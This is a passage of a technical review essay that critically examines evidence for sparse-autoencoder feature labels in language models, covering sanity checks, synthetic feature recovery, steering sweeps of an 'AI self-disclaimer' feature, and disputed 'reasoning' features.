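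Partial alignment may be enough for editing, especially when a mask can combine features. Suppose the mask selects $K$ features whose learned parts all point along the same $u$, and changes each feature by the same amount. The learned parts add up to $0.6K$. The random parts point in unrelated directions and mostly cancel, leaving a length of about $0.8\sqrt{K}$. With 16 features (an illustrative number), the edit pushes 9.6 along $u$ and 3.2 in a random direction. A single feature would push 0.6 along $u$ and 0.8 in a random direction, so a successful group edit is weak evidence that any one member would steer cleanly.

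The paper instead attributes editing performance largely to how well the random starting vectors cover the space. But a frozen decoder with the same kind of starting vectors scored only 0.562. The large difference between the two baselines is easier to explain if the soft-frozen decoder's performance came mostly from how training changed its directions, although the poor reconstruction probably accounts for some of the difference.

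Korznikov and colleagues also suspect that the directions in ordinary SAEs barely move from their starting points. After 5% of training, one SAE already explained 80% of the variance, compared with 86% at the end, and most of its directions were still close to where they began. But they published the comparison with starting directions only for the first tenth of training. The directions could change a lot later without improving reconstruction much, and those changes might affect what a feature means.

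The result still limits what one can infer from a good editing score. If a soft-frozen dictionary passes as easily as a trained one, passing is no reason to think that the SAE found the model's own units rather than that it has mostly random directions with a useful learned part. Passing is evidence against wholly random directions, which did worse.

A particular feature can still have a real effect. Suppose someone steers with a soft-frozen feature labelled "words expressing kindness" and the model starts to write kindly. The output claim is then true of that feature, however its direction arose, but this doesn't show that the model itself represents kindness along that direction. Steering with $r_i$ and $u_i$ separately would show which part produces the kindness, a more specific check than the usual comparison with an unrelated random direction. Korznikov and colleagues did not steer with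 single features, so nobody knows how often such a feature would pass.

In its February abstract, *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* concluded that current SAEs "do not reliably decompose models' internal mechanisms". The abstract in the 2026 programme of ICML, a machine-learning conference, concludes instead that current metrics cannot establish that an SAE has learned meaningful features. The evidence better supports this more cautious conclusion, because a test that fails to distinguish two dictionaries doesn't show that they are equally bad.

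### Recovering features known in advance

RAVEL needs a real language model, and nobody knows a real model's true features. Chanin points out that this makes it impossible to check directly whether SAEs with high RAVEL scores have learned the correct features. Korznikov and colleagues therefore also trained SAEs on artificial activations they built from known parts.

They drew 3,200 random directions in a space of 100 dimensions and called these the true features. Each artificial activation was a weighted sum of about 20 of them. The SAEs were set to have 3,200 features and the correct average number of active ones, two numbers that researchers never know for a real model. A true feature counted as recovered if some SAE direction had a cosine of at least 0.8 with it.

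| SAE design | All features equally common | Some features far more common |
|---|---|---|
| BatchTopK | 3 of 3,200 | 9% |
| JumpReLU | 3 of 3,200 | 7% |
| TopK | 99.9% | 43% |

The second setting is more realistic. A fourth design, Matryoshka, recovered one feature in the first setting and 7 to 9% of features in the second. BatchTopK and JumpReLU explained 71% of the variance in the second setting, so an autoencoder can reconstruct its inputs well even when most of its directions are wrong.

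The low percentages come with a qualification. The SAEs recovered almost exclusively the most common features, and these account for a large share of what happens in the data. The frequencies were spread evenly on a logarithmic scale from $10^{-5.5}$ to $10^{-1.2}$. If BatchTopK recovered exactly the most common 9%, those features made up

$$\frac{10^{-1.2} - 10^{-1.6}}{10^{-1.2} - 10^{-5.5}} \approx 60\%$$

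of all the occasions on which a true feature was present. For someone choosing an SAE feature to label and steer, the lower figure is more relevant. If each recovered direction has one SAE feature, fewer than one in ten of the dictionary's features point at something real.

TopK keeps a fixed number of features active on every input, whereas BatchTopK fixes only the average over a batch. TopK's near-perfect score in the first setting shows that the data contained enough information to find the true features, so the other designs failed because of how they learn. Korznikov and colleagues discount this success because partly random TopK SAEs also score about as well as trained ones on real activations. But that comparison uses the same metrics they call insufficient. If those metrics cannot show whether an SAE has found the right features, similar scores are not evidence that TopK failed to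 find the right features in Gemma.

The true features in this experiment also occurred independently, unlike concepts in language. Korznikov and colleagues later repeated the comparison on SynthSAEBench, a synthetic test with hierarchical and correlated features. TopK again did best. With 100 active features, the average cosine similarity between a true feature and its closest SAE direction was 0.83 for TopK and 0.38 to 0.50 for the other three designs.

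### Correct directions that never become active

Even a correctly recovered direction may not behave as its match to a true feature suggests. Bal examined this in *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (July 2026), using a small artificial model that compresses 32 known features into 8 dimensions. The model dropped the 10 least important features and represented the other 22 well. Bal trained two TopK SAEs on it, a good one and a deliberately poor one, matched each true feature to the closest SAE direction, and then ablated the matched directions and steered with them.

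Most matches in the good SAE had the predicted effect. Ablating the matched feature typically changed the intended output over 100 times as much as it changed the average other output. But 2 of the 22 matched features (9%) were never active when the true feature was present, even though their cosine similarity with it was above 0.999. In the poor SAE, 3 of the 18 recovered features (17%) had the same fault.

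Bal's abstract gives a much higher figure, with up to 77% of the features that pass a cosine of 0.90 never active. The 77% comes from an earlier run, in which 17 of the poor SAE's 22 closest matches were never active. Only one of those 17 had passed the 0.90 threshold, so 77% is the share among all closest matches, not among recovered features.

The two silent matches in the good SAE occurred because the model had saved space by storing some pairs of features along the same line in opposite directions. For each such pair, the SAE learned one direction. Its encoder cannot return a negative number, so the SAE feature was active for one member of the pair and silent for the other. Ablating the SAE feature had no effect on the silent member, but steering with it in the negative direction raised the silent member's output 310 times as much as the average other output in one case and 203 times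 as much in the other.

Here, steering with an SAE feature has a highly specific effect, even though the feature doesn't detect the concept at all. In a language model, the same arrangement might produce a feature that is active on tax law while the opposite direction represents sonnets (an invented example). A labeller would call this feature "tax law", and someone who then clamped it to a large negative value and got poetry would probably blame damage to the model, when the clamping had moved the activation to where sonnets normally put it.

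How often this happens in real SAEs is an open question. Bal also tested a published SAE for GPT-2 Small on 83 concepts, each defined by eight prompts about it and eight about something else. Bal had to lower the cosine threshold to 0.5 because the concept directions were estimated from those prompts. Seven concepts passed, and for one of them the matched feature was never active. One SAE feature was the closest match for eight of the 83 concepts, including astronomy, cryptography and law.

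## A feature labelled "AI self-disclaimer" steered at many strengths

Bal discovered what the silent features did only by also steering them in the negative direction. People usually check a label by steering one feature at one strength and reading the output. Michael Riegler and Birk Torpmann-Hagen argue in *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features* that this check covers a single cell of a larger grid, and that the results in the other cells can change the label.

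Each row of the grid is a different intervention: steering the labelled feature alone, several features together, or a random direction that moves the activations equally far. The columns are negative and positive steering coefficients. Each row shows how the behaviour changes with steering strength. Comparing rows shows whether the features together have an effect that none has alone, and whether any change of that size to the activations would have the same effect.

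### Disclaimers in Qwen

The researchers first asked Qwen3-1.7B-Instruct, a small model from Alibaba, introspective questions such as "what fascinates you?". 81.7% of its answers contained at least one of eight nouns, including "consciousness" and "existence", compared with only 0.3% of its answers about recipes and car repairs. The researchers then ranked SAE features by how much more active they were on the introspective answers and studied the top 50. They labelled one of these "AI self-disclaimer" because the answers that activated it most typically opened with a phrase like "I don't have personal thoughts or emotions".

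They then scaled the feature's direction to length one, multiplied it by a coefficient, and added the result at every token. The model's activations at that layer have an average length of about 1,577 on the prompts, so a coefficient of 500 adds a vector about a third as long. At each coefficient, the model answered eight questions about its own nature twelve times each.

| Coefficient | −1000 | −500 | 0 | +500 | +1000 |
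|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers with a disclaimer | 3.1% | 72.9% | 87.5% | 34.4% | 0% |
| Answers flagged as broken | 10.4% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 2.1% |
| Variety of words, relative to unsteered text | 0.58 | 0.94 | 1 | 0.46 | 0.16 |

A single run at −1000 would have seemed to confirm the label, since suppressing the feature almost eliminated the disclaimers. But a run at +500 would have counted against it, because turning up a disclaimer feature shouldn't reduce disclaimers, and this cut them by more than half. Instead, the model often took on the voice of a contemplative philosopher. Asked whether it was sentient, it wrote "I am deep in contemplation and introspection". Words typical of this voice rose from 0.62 to 15.2 per hundred. On eight new introspective prompts, disclaimers were less common before steering (23%), but steering in either direction again made them rarer.

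### Curves that rise and fall

A behaviour that fades as steering gets stronger does not have to mean that the direction has two meanings. Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau (2026), in *Towards Understanding Steering Strength*, proved for a simplified language model that most words belonging to a steered concept become more likely and then less likely as the strength increases, while the concept as a whole keeps becoming more likely. One can see why by supposing that the logit of each word $t$ changes in proportion to the coefficient $c$, with its own slope $m_t$. Its probability then changes according to

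$$\frac{d}{dc}\log p_t = m_t - \sum_u p_u m_u$$

A word gains probability only while its slope is above the current average, which rises as the words with the steepest slopes become more likely.

Suppose disclaimers start with a probability of 30% and a slope of 1, contemplative phrases start with 1% and a slope of 2, and everything else has a slope of 0 (invented figures). The probability of a disclaimer rises to 64% at $c = 2$, then falls to 35% at $c = 4$ and 7% at $c = 6$, where contemplative phrases reach 93%. The direction has the same effect on the logits throughout. If disclaimers and contemplative phrases are both ways for a model to talk about its inner life, a label naming that broader subject would fit the whole curve.

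The theorem concerns steering vectors and treats a concept as a fixed set of words. Taimeskhanov and colleagues also tested eleven language models and found the same rise and fall for single words. When a judging model rated the presence of the whole concept, the ratings mostly kept rising, except in cases where punctuation displaced the concept's words. The Qwen experiment counted disclaimers by matching ten patterns of stock phrases, which are closer to single words than to a concept.

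Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen used two other features to show what else a sweep can produce. For each, they measured the share of answers containing any of the eight philosophical nouns. With a feature labelled "humans creating art", the share rose from 0% at −1000 to 50% without steering and 98.6% at +500, then slipped to 91.7% at +1000. They call this response monotonic. With a feature labelled "metaphysical questions", the share fell from 51.4% at +500 to 1.4% at +1000, but 88.9% of the answers at +1000 were loops or nonsense. They count a turn in the curve as a real change of behaviour only if the text remains coherent there, so this fall was a breakdown.

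However, the art feature's steady response is little evidence for its label. Steering a feature for humans creating art should increase talk of art, but the researchers counted philosophical words.

### Damaged text that passes the checks

The disclaimer feature only partly meets the coherence requirement. The detector behind the "flagged as broken" figures flags an answer if it is shorter than 20 characters, repeats one word at least six times in a row, or contains at least 21 identical characters in a row. It has no rule for repeated phrases, so it flagged nothing at +500, even though most of the answers kept recycling phrases such as "I ponder on the nature".

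Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen therefore also measured variety, dividing the number of different words in an answer by the total number of words. At +500, this ratio was less than half its unsteered value. An answer counted as intact if it repeated no five-word sequence and had a ratio of at least 0.6. Only 12 of the 96 answers at +500 were intact, compared with 89 without steering. Qwen's answers were getting worse at the strength where its behaviour changed most, as Claude 3 Sonnet's did outside its range of −5 to 5.

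Another common check runs the steered text through the unsteered model and averages how surprising each token is:

$$\mathrm{NLL} = -\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p(\text{token}_t \mid \text{earlier tokens})$$

Qwen's ordinary answers score about 0.32. Suppose, using invented figures, that an odd ten-token sentence scores 3 per token the first time and 0.05 per token on each repeat, because the model has just seen it. Written ten times, the sentence averages 0.345 per token, close to the score of an ordinary answer. A coherent answer in an unexpected style might average 2 and look much worse.

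The real results show the same reversal. One feature made Qwen write strings like "I, as, have, no, personal, feelings", which scored only 1.3 times the baseline, while the disclaimer feature at +500 scored 6.8 times the baseline. *Extracting and Steering Emotion Representations in Small Language Models* (Jeong, 2026) used perplexity, the exponential of this average. When Jeong steered two versions of Gemma 3 1B towards emotions with ten times the strength, the text became repetitive and its perplexity fell, from 39.8 to 25.1 in one version and from 60.5 to 19.6 in the other. In *Steering at the Source* (2026), perplexity also did not fully match the loss of coherence in steered text, as rated by a judging model.

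Variety isn't a complete substitute either, because a list of random words would score well. In one Qwen condition, the ratio was 0.95 while the three rules flagged 30.6% of the answers. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen chose the threshold for intact answers by looking at examples, and nobody has compared it with human ratings.

### The "we" voice in Gemma

The result was cleaner in Gemma 2 2B, where the steered feature's label combined AI self-disclaimers with comparisons to humans. The model answered three introspective prompts twelve times each. The share of answers with disclaimers fell from 97.2% without steering to 61.1% at a coefficient of −200, while the share written mainly as "we" rose from 5.6% to 100%. The output had not broken down, since the variety of words stayed at 0.98 of its usual level and 88.9% of the answers were intact.

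But "we" did not simply replace the disclaimers. If every answer at −200 used "we" and 61.1% contained a disclaimer, then the model changed its pronoun in every answer but dropped the disclaimer in only 38.9% of them.

Pushing the feature down reduced disclaimers, as its label implies, to 61.1% at −200 and 2.8% at −400, though the text at −400 was very repetitive. Pushing it up to +200 left them at 97.2%, where there was hardly any room for more. The "we" could not be predicted from the label, but a label for what a feature adds does not have to describe what the model does when the feature is pushed down.

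*AbsTopK* (2025) points out that an ordinary SAE, whose activations cannot go below zero, needs two features with opposite directions to represent a concept with two opposite sides. The "we" voice might therefore belong to another feature with roughly the opposite direction to this one. One could search the dictionary for such a feature and read the texts that activate it. If they are full of "we", the disclaimer label can stay.

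The effect contradicts the label in Qwen, where most of the text is damaged, but hardly does so in Gemma, where the text is fine.

### Three features at once

For the joint condition, Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen steered Qwen with the disclaimer feature, a feature labelled "philosophy of mind" and one labelled "wonder/cosmos". The cosines between their directions are small, at −0.018, 0.236 and 0.110, so the sum of the three has length

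$$\sqrt{3 + 2(-0.018 + 0.236 + 0.110)} \approx 1.91$$

A joint coefficient of −500 therefore moves the activations almost as far as −1000 does for one feature.

When the researchers suppressed a single feature at −500, the model still wrote sensible recipes and instructions for changing a tyre. When they suppressed all three, many answers kept their layout but lost their content. One soup recipe was titled "BASIC TOMOATO SOUP RECIOPLEY" and listed "Tomato Vc. 100+" as its main ingredient. A detector for such placeholder codes flagged 7 of 72 answers, including 4 of the 12 recipes.

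To test whether suppressing any three features would have done this, the researchers assembled five other sets of three, with similar cosines and the same total length, from features that were active on recipes and repair instructions. None of the 360 answers contained placeholders, but many were damaged in other ways. The three rules flagged between 8.3% and 54.2% of each set's answers, compared with 4.2% for the original set.

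Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen conclude that the three features can substitute for one another individually but are jointly necessary for "grounded composition", meaning fluent text with real content. The joint steering shows that a large push in the features' combined direction removes the text's content in an unusual way, but it does not show that the features are necessary. They were chosen because they were much more active on introspective answers than on recipes, so during a recipe there was probably little activation to remove. For the philosophy feature, the average difference between the two kinds of answer was about 12. If the SAE's directions have length one, a coefficient of −500 is about forty times that size and pushes the activations far below anything the feature could represent. Setting the three features to zero while the model writes a recipe would test whether it needs them.

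### What the random directions rule out

To check whether steering this strongly in any direction would produce placeholders, the researchers tried 50 random directions at −1000. Only 6 of 2,400 answers (0.25%) were flagged, compared with 9.7% for the joint set. The researchers read the six and found that most were false alarms, such as "fiscal year (FY)". On recipes alone, 2 of 400 answers were flagged for random directions and 4 of 12 for the joint set.

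The match between the conditions rests on two measurements: how much longer the activations become, and their cosine with the original. For a push of length $L$ at right angles to an activation of length $h$, these are

$$\text{length ratio} = \sqrt{1 + L^2/h^2}, \qquad \cos = \frac{1}{\sqrt{1 + L^2/h^2}}$$

so each is just the inverse of the other. The measured values for the random directions, 1.58 and 0.64, fit this closely. Matching both therefore establishes little more than that the pushes were equally long. It leaves open how sensitive the later layers are to each direction.

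The detector is also biased towards this result. One of its patterns is the string "Vc." followed by a number, which comes from the joint set's soup recipe. The gap mostly disappears on general measures. The three rules flagged 8.5% of the answers with random directions and 4.2% with the joint set, and the variety of words was 0.65 of normal with random directions and 0.56 with the joint set. The comparison supports the claim that the joint set does a particular kind of damage, but not that it does much more damage than random directions.

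The Gemma results are better evidence on that point because the researchers used only the general rules for Gemma. A joint push of +200 along three Gemma features damaged 58.3% of the answers on recipes and repairs, while pushes of the same length in random directions damaged 1.7%.

The third model, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, was the only one whose SAE was trained on the same version of the model that the researchers steered. The contrast with random directions held there too, but the joint set's special effect did not fully replicate. At −10, the joint set damaged 20.8% of the answers on recipes and repairs, while its leading feature alone damaged none. When the researchers increased the single push to −17.9 to match the length of the joint push, it damaged 12.5% and reduced word variety about as much (to 0.27 of normal, against 0.30). Most of the apparent joint effect therefore came from the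 size of the push. With positive coefficients, the joint set did reduce variety more than an equally long single push, to 0.42 against 0.79. The researchers had predicted that the effect would appear only with positive coefficients and that the text would stay coherent, and they report that both predictions were partly wrong.

Random directions can alter behaviour too. In *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs* (2026), one shifted the measured behaviour by 6.6 to 7.8 percentage points. They can also be too weak a baseline. *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2* (Lee and Heimersheim, 2024) found that uniformly random directions changed the model's predictions less than random directions of the same length drawn to resemble real activations. SAE features always had more effect than the uniform directions, but only some SAEs had features with more effect than the realistic ones. A weak baseline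 could also explain part of the gap in Gemma and Llama.

Luo, Liang and Xuan (2026), in *SteerCheck*, propose matching directions by how much they disturb the model's output on neutral prompts. For small pushes along a direction $v$ this disturbance is roughly

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,c^2\, v^\top F v$$

where the matrix $F$ describes how sensitive the output is to movement in each direction. Two directions of equal length can give very different values, so each needs its own coefficient $c$.

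Even with this correction, a steering vector can easily have a larger effect than random directions. Luo and colleagues tested a steering vector against flattery in Qwen3 14B, and none of 320 random directions had as large an effect. They also built 320 directions from the vector's own training examples by swapping the positive and negative example in randomly chosen pairs. Four of these had a larger effect than the original vector, and all four had a cosine above 0.8 with it, while the random directions were almost at right angles to it. Comparing a feature labelled "AI self-disclaimer" with random directions therefore does little to show whether a similar direction, such as one for introspection in general, would have the same effect.

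### Fifty features and no further case

Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen don't estimate how common such changes of behaviour are, but they screened all 50 top-ranked Qwen features, using 12,000 answers and a criterion fixed beforehand. A feature qualified if its characteristic words became at least 30 percentage points less common than at their peak, while the text still passed the three rules and its surprise stayed below twice the normal level. One feature qualified, the one that produced comma-separated strings.

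The rule could not have found the case that prompted it, because at +500 the disclaimer feature's characteristic words became more common, appearing in 97.9% of answers, and the surprise was far over the limit. So the researchers tried again with a general measure of how much the vocabulary had shifted, and had AI judges examine the ten largest shifts that passed a stricter coherence check. The judges, who were told to reject by default, called all ten degenerate. The disclaimer feature at +500 ranked second by this measure, so it was presumably among the ten. The art feature, the example of a steady and coherent response, was also among them.

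The researchers attribute the empty result to Qwen, whose text is already repetitive at the strengths where its style changes, and they have not run the screen on Gemma or Llama. The spacing of the strengths may also matter. The published sweep of the disclaimer feature includes no strengths between 0 and +500, the range in which to look for contemplative answers that are still coherent. There is no obvious substitute for a finer sweep. On Qwen3 8B, Khan and colleagues could predict from the SAE's geometry whether a feature would steer at all, but not which of the responsive features would need stronger steering.

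A finer grid makes it more likely that some cell will look striking by chance. In *How Far Can You Steer?*, Raj (2026) guards against this by choosing each steering vector's layer and strength on one set of questions, then testing the same settings on another. The effects on behaviour carried over well, with a rank correlation of 0.945. Preserving the model's abilities was harder. When Raj allowed a loss of at most one percentage point on three benchmarks, only 37.5% of the chosen settings kept both their effect and the model's accuracy on new questions. With three points allowed, 72.7% did.

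### A wrong label or an incomplete one

Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen regard the Qwen label as incomplete because, in their view, disclaimers and contemplation are two surface forms of one direction, and the label names only the form that appears at ordinary activations. A simpler possibility is that the label was a poor summary from the start. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen gave Claude Opus 4.7 the four answers that activated the feature most and asked for a short description. In two separate runs, it described introspective self-reflection and did not mention disclaimers, although half of the answers opened with one. If the feature is labelled "introspective self-reflection", a contemplative voice at +500 is expected. The steering result is then evidence against "AI self-disclaimer" and for a label that the activating texts already supported.

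The researchers prefer a third description, which they consider more informative about what the feature does. Both runs produced it in the same words from twelve answers steered at +500: "introspective philosophical contemplation framing applied indiscriminately to any topic". But the researchers had added the direction to every prompt, including the one about tomato soup, so "applied indiscriminately to any topic" describes the experiment and would probably fit many features added in the same way.

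The weight of the result at +500 also depends on whether the feature ever reaches that strength without steering. If it doesn't, success or failure at that strength is only weak evidence about the label. The result refutes the prediction that turning the feature up always yields more disclaimers, but it is much weaker evidence about what the feature contributes when the model activates it without steering.

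Checking where the feature activates in ordinary text could help test the label without steering. If its strongest activations occur in contemplative passages without disclaimers, "AI self-disclaimer" is wrong about what the feature detects. If they occur almost only in disclaimers, the label correctly describes what the feature detects, and the contemplative voice is a side effect of strong steering. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen based their labels on the model's answers to twenty introspective prompts, and they leave open what a large general collection of text would show.

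## Features labelled "reasoning"

The label "reasoning" is harder to confirm than "coffee" or "AI self-disclaimer". An AI disclaimer consists of recognisable phrases, but reasoning is a process. A model can reason without using the words that usually go with it, and those words can also appear when it is not reasoning.

In *I Have Covered All the Bases Here*, Galichin, Dontsov and colleagues (2026) looked for reasoning features in an eight-billion-parameter Llama model trained on the outputs of DeepSeek-R1, which writes out long chains of thought before it answers. They present steering as causal evidence for the labels. Their institute, AIRI in Moscow, describes the steering experiments as a way to prove that the features are "genuinely linked to reasoning".

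### A score built from ten words

Galichin and colleagues first compared DeepSeek-R1's reasoning on a set of problems with the reference solutions. They listed the words that were much more frequent in the reasoning, removed those that are common in books, and chose ten of the rest. The ten words, which include "wait", "maybe" and "alternatively", express hesitation and second thoughts.

They then scored each of the 65,536 features of an SAE at layer 19. A token counts as near a reasoning word if it falls in a window from two tokens before the word to three tokens after it. If $\mu_i$ is the average activation of feature $i$, the score is

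$$\text{ReasonScore}_i = \frac{\mu_i^{\text{near}}}{\sum_j \mu_j^{\text{near}}}\,H_i^{0.7} - \frac{\mu_i^{\text{far}}}{\sum_j \mu_j^{\text{far}}}$$

The fractions are the feature's shares of the SAE's total activation near the words and away from them. $H_i$ measures how evenly the feature responds to the ten words, from 0 if it is active around only one to 1 if it is equally active around all ten. If a feature responds equally to two words and ignores the rest, $H_i$ is about 0.30 and the first term shrinks to 43% of its size. This penalty removes a detector for "wait", but a detector for hesitant words in general would get the full score.

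Galichin and colleagues read the texts that activated the 200 highest-scoring features and kept 46 features that seemed to express uncertainty, exploration or reflection. To be kept, a feature also had to affect the logits of words related to reasoning. Because they selected the features partly for promoting such words, steered text full of "wait" and "alternatively" would be little evidence that the features do anything more.

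They also had GPT-4o describe what changed when they steered with each feature. It placed 41 of the 46 in groups related to reasoning. But the groups included "semantic elaboration" and "structural and logical organization", which could describe many changes to a maths solution.

### What steering changed

In their main experiment, Galichin and colleagues measured how steering affected accuracy. They first tried ten of the features on MATH-500, a set of 500 maths problems, and chose to add each feature's direction at twice its maximum activation. They then screened all 46 features on the same problems. Nine raised accuracy by at least half a percentage point, 29 had little effect or lowered it by up to two points, and eight lowered it by up to four.

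They took the nine best, plus one that made answers much shorter, and tested them on two further benchmarks: AIME 2024, which has 30 competition maths problems, and GPQA Diamond, which has graduate-level science questions. The model answered each question four times and the most common answer counted. Without steering, the model scored 53.3% on AIME, 93.2% on MATH-500 and 50% on GPQA, and its reasoning averaged about 12,400, 3,900 and 7,900 tokens. The paper gives results for seven of the ten features. The table shows how far each feature moved accuracy, in percentage points, and in brackets how much longer or shorter the reasoning became:

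| Feature turned up | AIME 2024 | MATH-500 | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3942 | +3.4 (−10%) | −0.2 (−13%) | −3.5 (−15%) |
| 4395, reflection | +3.4 (+19%) | +2.2 (+5%) | +2.0 (+8%) |
| 16441 | +6.7 (+13%) | +1.8 (+5%) | +4.0 (+5%) |
| 16778 | +3.4 (+14%) | +0.8 (+21%) | +1.0 (+14%) |
| 25953, exploration | +6.7 (+3%) | +1.0 (+8%) | +3.0 (+3%) |
| 46691, reflection | +3.4 (+13%) | +1.0 (+8%) | +4.0 (+1%) |
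| 61104, uncertainty | +13.4 (−3%) | +1.8 (−8%) | +3.0 (−5%) |

The abstract reports a gain of 2.2 points with reasoning that is 20.5% longer, but those figures come from different features. Steering feature 4395 raised the MATH-500 score by 2.2 points with about 5% more text, while steering feature 16778 produced 20.5% more text and raised the score by 0.8 points. The paper also reports that seven of the ten features consistently increased both accuracy and length, but only five of the seven features in its table did so.

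The largest gain, 13.4 points on AIME, amounts to four problems out of 30. Scores on such a small test vary a lot by chance. *Evaluation is All You Need* (2025) ran a larger model of the same family repeatedly without changing it, and the model's AIME score ranged from 56.7% to 80%. *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (2025) reports a score of 52.3% for another, with a spread of 6.3 points. Taking the most common of four answers should reduce this variation somewhat. If it leaves each score with a standard deviation of five points, and steering has no effect, the best of ten features would still beat the unsteered score by 13.4 points or more about one time in six.

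The model scored higher on AIME when steered with each of the seven features than when unsteered, but all seven comparisons use the same unsteered score, so one unluckily low baseline would make every feature look helpful. The MATH-500 gains have a different weakness, since the researchers chose nine of the ten features based on their results on that benchmark. Several repeated runs of the unsteered model, and of the model steered along random directions, would resolve much of this uncertainty, but the paper's main results include neither.

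### Inserting three words

In January 2026, Ma, Liang and colleagues challenged the label in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, asking whether these features respond to reasoning or to the wording that comes with it. They studied six models, including the one Galichin and colleagues had used.

Their candidates were the features whose activation differed most between reasoning text and ordinary web text. They recorded each feature's highest activation in each 64-token passage, then measured the difference between the two kinds of passage with Cohen's $d$, the gap between the averages divided by the pooled standard deviation. They kept the top 100 features for each combination of model, layer and reasoning dataset.

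Next they found the tokens on which each feature was most active and inserted a few, typically three, into web text that contained no reasoning. This could activate the feature because the residual stream at a word such as "wait" carries much information about that word, whatever the passage is about. If the encoder's weights respond to that information, the feature becomes active there. A passage's score is its highest activation, so a single token is enough to raise it.

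In the main experiments, between 45% and 90% of the candidates responded to at least one of eight ways of inserting tokens. However, the threshold for a response was a generous $d = 0.2$. If activations follow a normal distribution, a passage with inserted tokens would have a higher activation than one without them only about 56% of the time at that threshold, and 71% of the time at the stricter threshold of 0.8. On the SAE from Galichin and colleagues, 77 of 100 features passed the 0.2 threshold with one dataset and 59 with the other, while 46 and 25 passed the 0.8 threshold.

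Inserted words also didn't fully reproduce the effect of reasoning text. In one Gemma model, they raised the average activation from 417 to 550, close to the 558 for real reasoning, but the median rose only from 26 to 69, compared with 144 for real reasoning. None of the eight methods used unrelated words as a control, so some of the rise could come from inserting out-of-place words of any kind.

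A strong response to an inserted word counts against the label "reasoning", but not against a label for a subject. Inserting "Golden Gate" into a recipe would presumably activate the bridge feature, which fits its label because the recipe would then mention the bridge. If inserting "wait" activates a "reasoning" feature, the label doesn't fit, because the added word doesn't make the recipe an argument.

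### Counterexamples written by another model

Some features hardly responded to inserted words. Ma and colleagues took up to 20 of these from each combination and had Gemini 3 Pro look for counterexamples:

1. Gemini read the feature's strongest examples and proposed a pattern that the feature might detect.
2. It wrote passages that followed the pattern but contained no reasoning. One of these counted if it activated the feature to more than half of its maximum on reasoning text.
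3. It paraphrased the reasoning passages that had activated the feature most, keeping the content and changing the style. One of these counted if the activation stayed below 5% of the maximum.
4. It revised its guess and tried again, for up to ten rounds, stopping once it had three counterexamples of each kind.

Gemini then assessed each of the 248 features and classified none as a genuine reasoning feature. One was active on a solution that began "Initially, I need to examine the provided numbers" and worked out how many stickers Jane had left. It was also active on a passage about stocking a break room with coffee "effectively" and "comprehensively", but not on a plainer version of the sticker problem with the same subtraction. The label "first-person planning style" fits that behaviour much better than "reasoning".

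Other counterexamples are less convincing. Ma and colleagues count deliberate planning as reasoning, but in one passage that was supposed to contain no reasoning, a prisoner works out how to reach a ventilation shaft before the guards return. One paraphrase that was supposed to preserve the reasoning only states that ethical risks are greatest when developers collect data. A feature that activated on the prisoner passage but not on the paraphrase might well be tracking reasoning.

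The test should also be run on features with well-established labels, to estimate how often a correctly labelled feature fails. Gemini gets five attempts of each kind in every round, so it could perhaps find three exceptions to almost any label. If correctly labelled features failed four times in five (an invented rate), a failure would lower the odds in favour of the label by only a fifth.

Ma and colleagues offer a mathematical reason to expect features for cues rather than reasoning. They treat an activation as the sum of a cue of size $a$ along one direction and a reasoning component of size $b$ spread evenly over $k-1$ others. If the directions are at right angles, the SAE's sparsity penalty $\lambda$ shrinks each component by $\lambda/2$ and removes any smaller than that. With $a = b = 1$, $\lambda = 1$ and 100 reasoning directions, the SAE keeps the cue at half its size but removes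 the reasoning components, which are typically about 0.1 each. This explains how an SAE could miss reasoning even when its dictionary contains the right directions. But they assume that reasoning has no stable direction of its own, which is much of what is in dispute.

### Three rival labels

Neither study settles whether a feature means "reasoning", "words typical of reasoning" or just "keep writing". The three labels make different predictions:

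| Label | When the feature is active | Length when turned up | Accuracy when turned up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning | During reasoning in any wording | Often longer, but shorter if the reasoning improves | Higher on problems that need more or better reasoning |
| Words typical of reasoning | Around those words, in any text | Probably longer, since "wait" invites another check | Higher only if the extra checks help |
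| Keep writing | Where the model is about to continue instead of finishing | Longer on every task | Higher only where the model would have stopped too soon |

The most famous output in the study fits all three. Asked to convert a point to polar coordinates, the unsteered model got the right answer in about 1,500 tokens. The steered model gave the same answer in about 2,000, after checking its work by other methods and writing "I think I've covered all the bases here".

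Feature 61104 distinguishes between the labels better, because turning it up raised accuracy on all three benchmarks while shortening the reasoning by 3 to 8%, which "keep writing" cannot explain. But Galichin and colleagues labelled this feature "uncertainty", and a more uncertain model would presumably hesitate and write more. Feature 3942, also one of the 46 reasoning features, doesn't fit "keep writing" either. Turning it up shortened the reasoning by 10 to 15%, but it also lowered accuracy on GPQA by 3.5 points.

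One can separate "reasoning" from its typical words by preventing a model from writing them. In *Revisiting Anthropomorphic Reflection Markers in Large Language Model Reasoning*, Yu, Nakanishi and Cheng (2026) banned "wait", "hmm", "alternatively" and about thirty other words in two smaller models trained on DeepSeek-R1's outputs. The larger model became slightly more accurate on three of four benchmarks, and the models could still check their work in other words. Banning random words of similar frequency gave lower accuracy. Galichin and colleagues, by contrast, report that their ten words play a functional role in reasoning.

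The disagreement may come partly from a limit on answer length. Yu and colleagues stopped every answer at 4,096 tokens, and their larger model solved only 21.6% of the AIME problems without any ban, whereas the same model scored 52.3% in *A Sober Look*. Under such a limit, a ban could help merely by letting the model finish before the cutoff. Even so, the surviving checks show that the activity can occur without the words. Nobody has yet steered with feature 61104 while banning these words. If the gain persisted under the ban, "words typical of reasoning" would no longer be enough to explain it.

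The same ambiguity affects attempts to steer towards particular strategies. Fang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Controllable LLM Reasoning via Sparse Autoencoder-Based Steering*, choose features by how much they promote keywords for strategies such as backtracking. If steering with such a feature improves answers, the feature is useful whether it represents backtracking or only its vocabulary.

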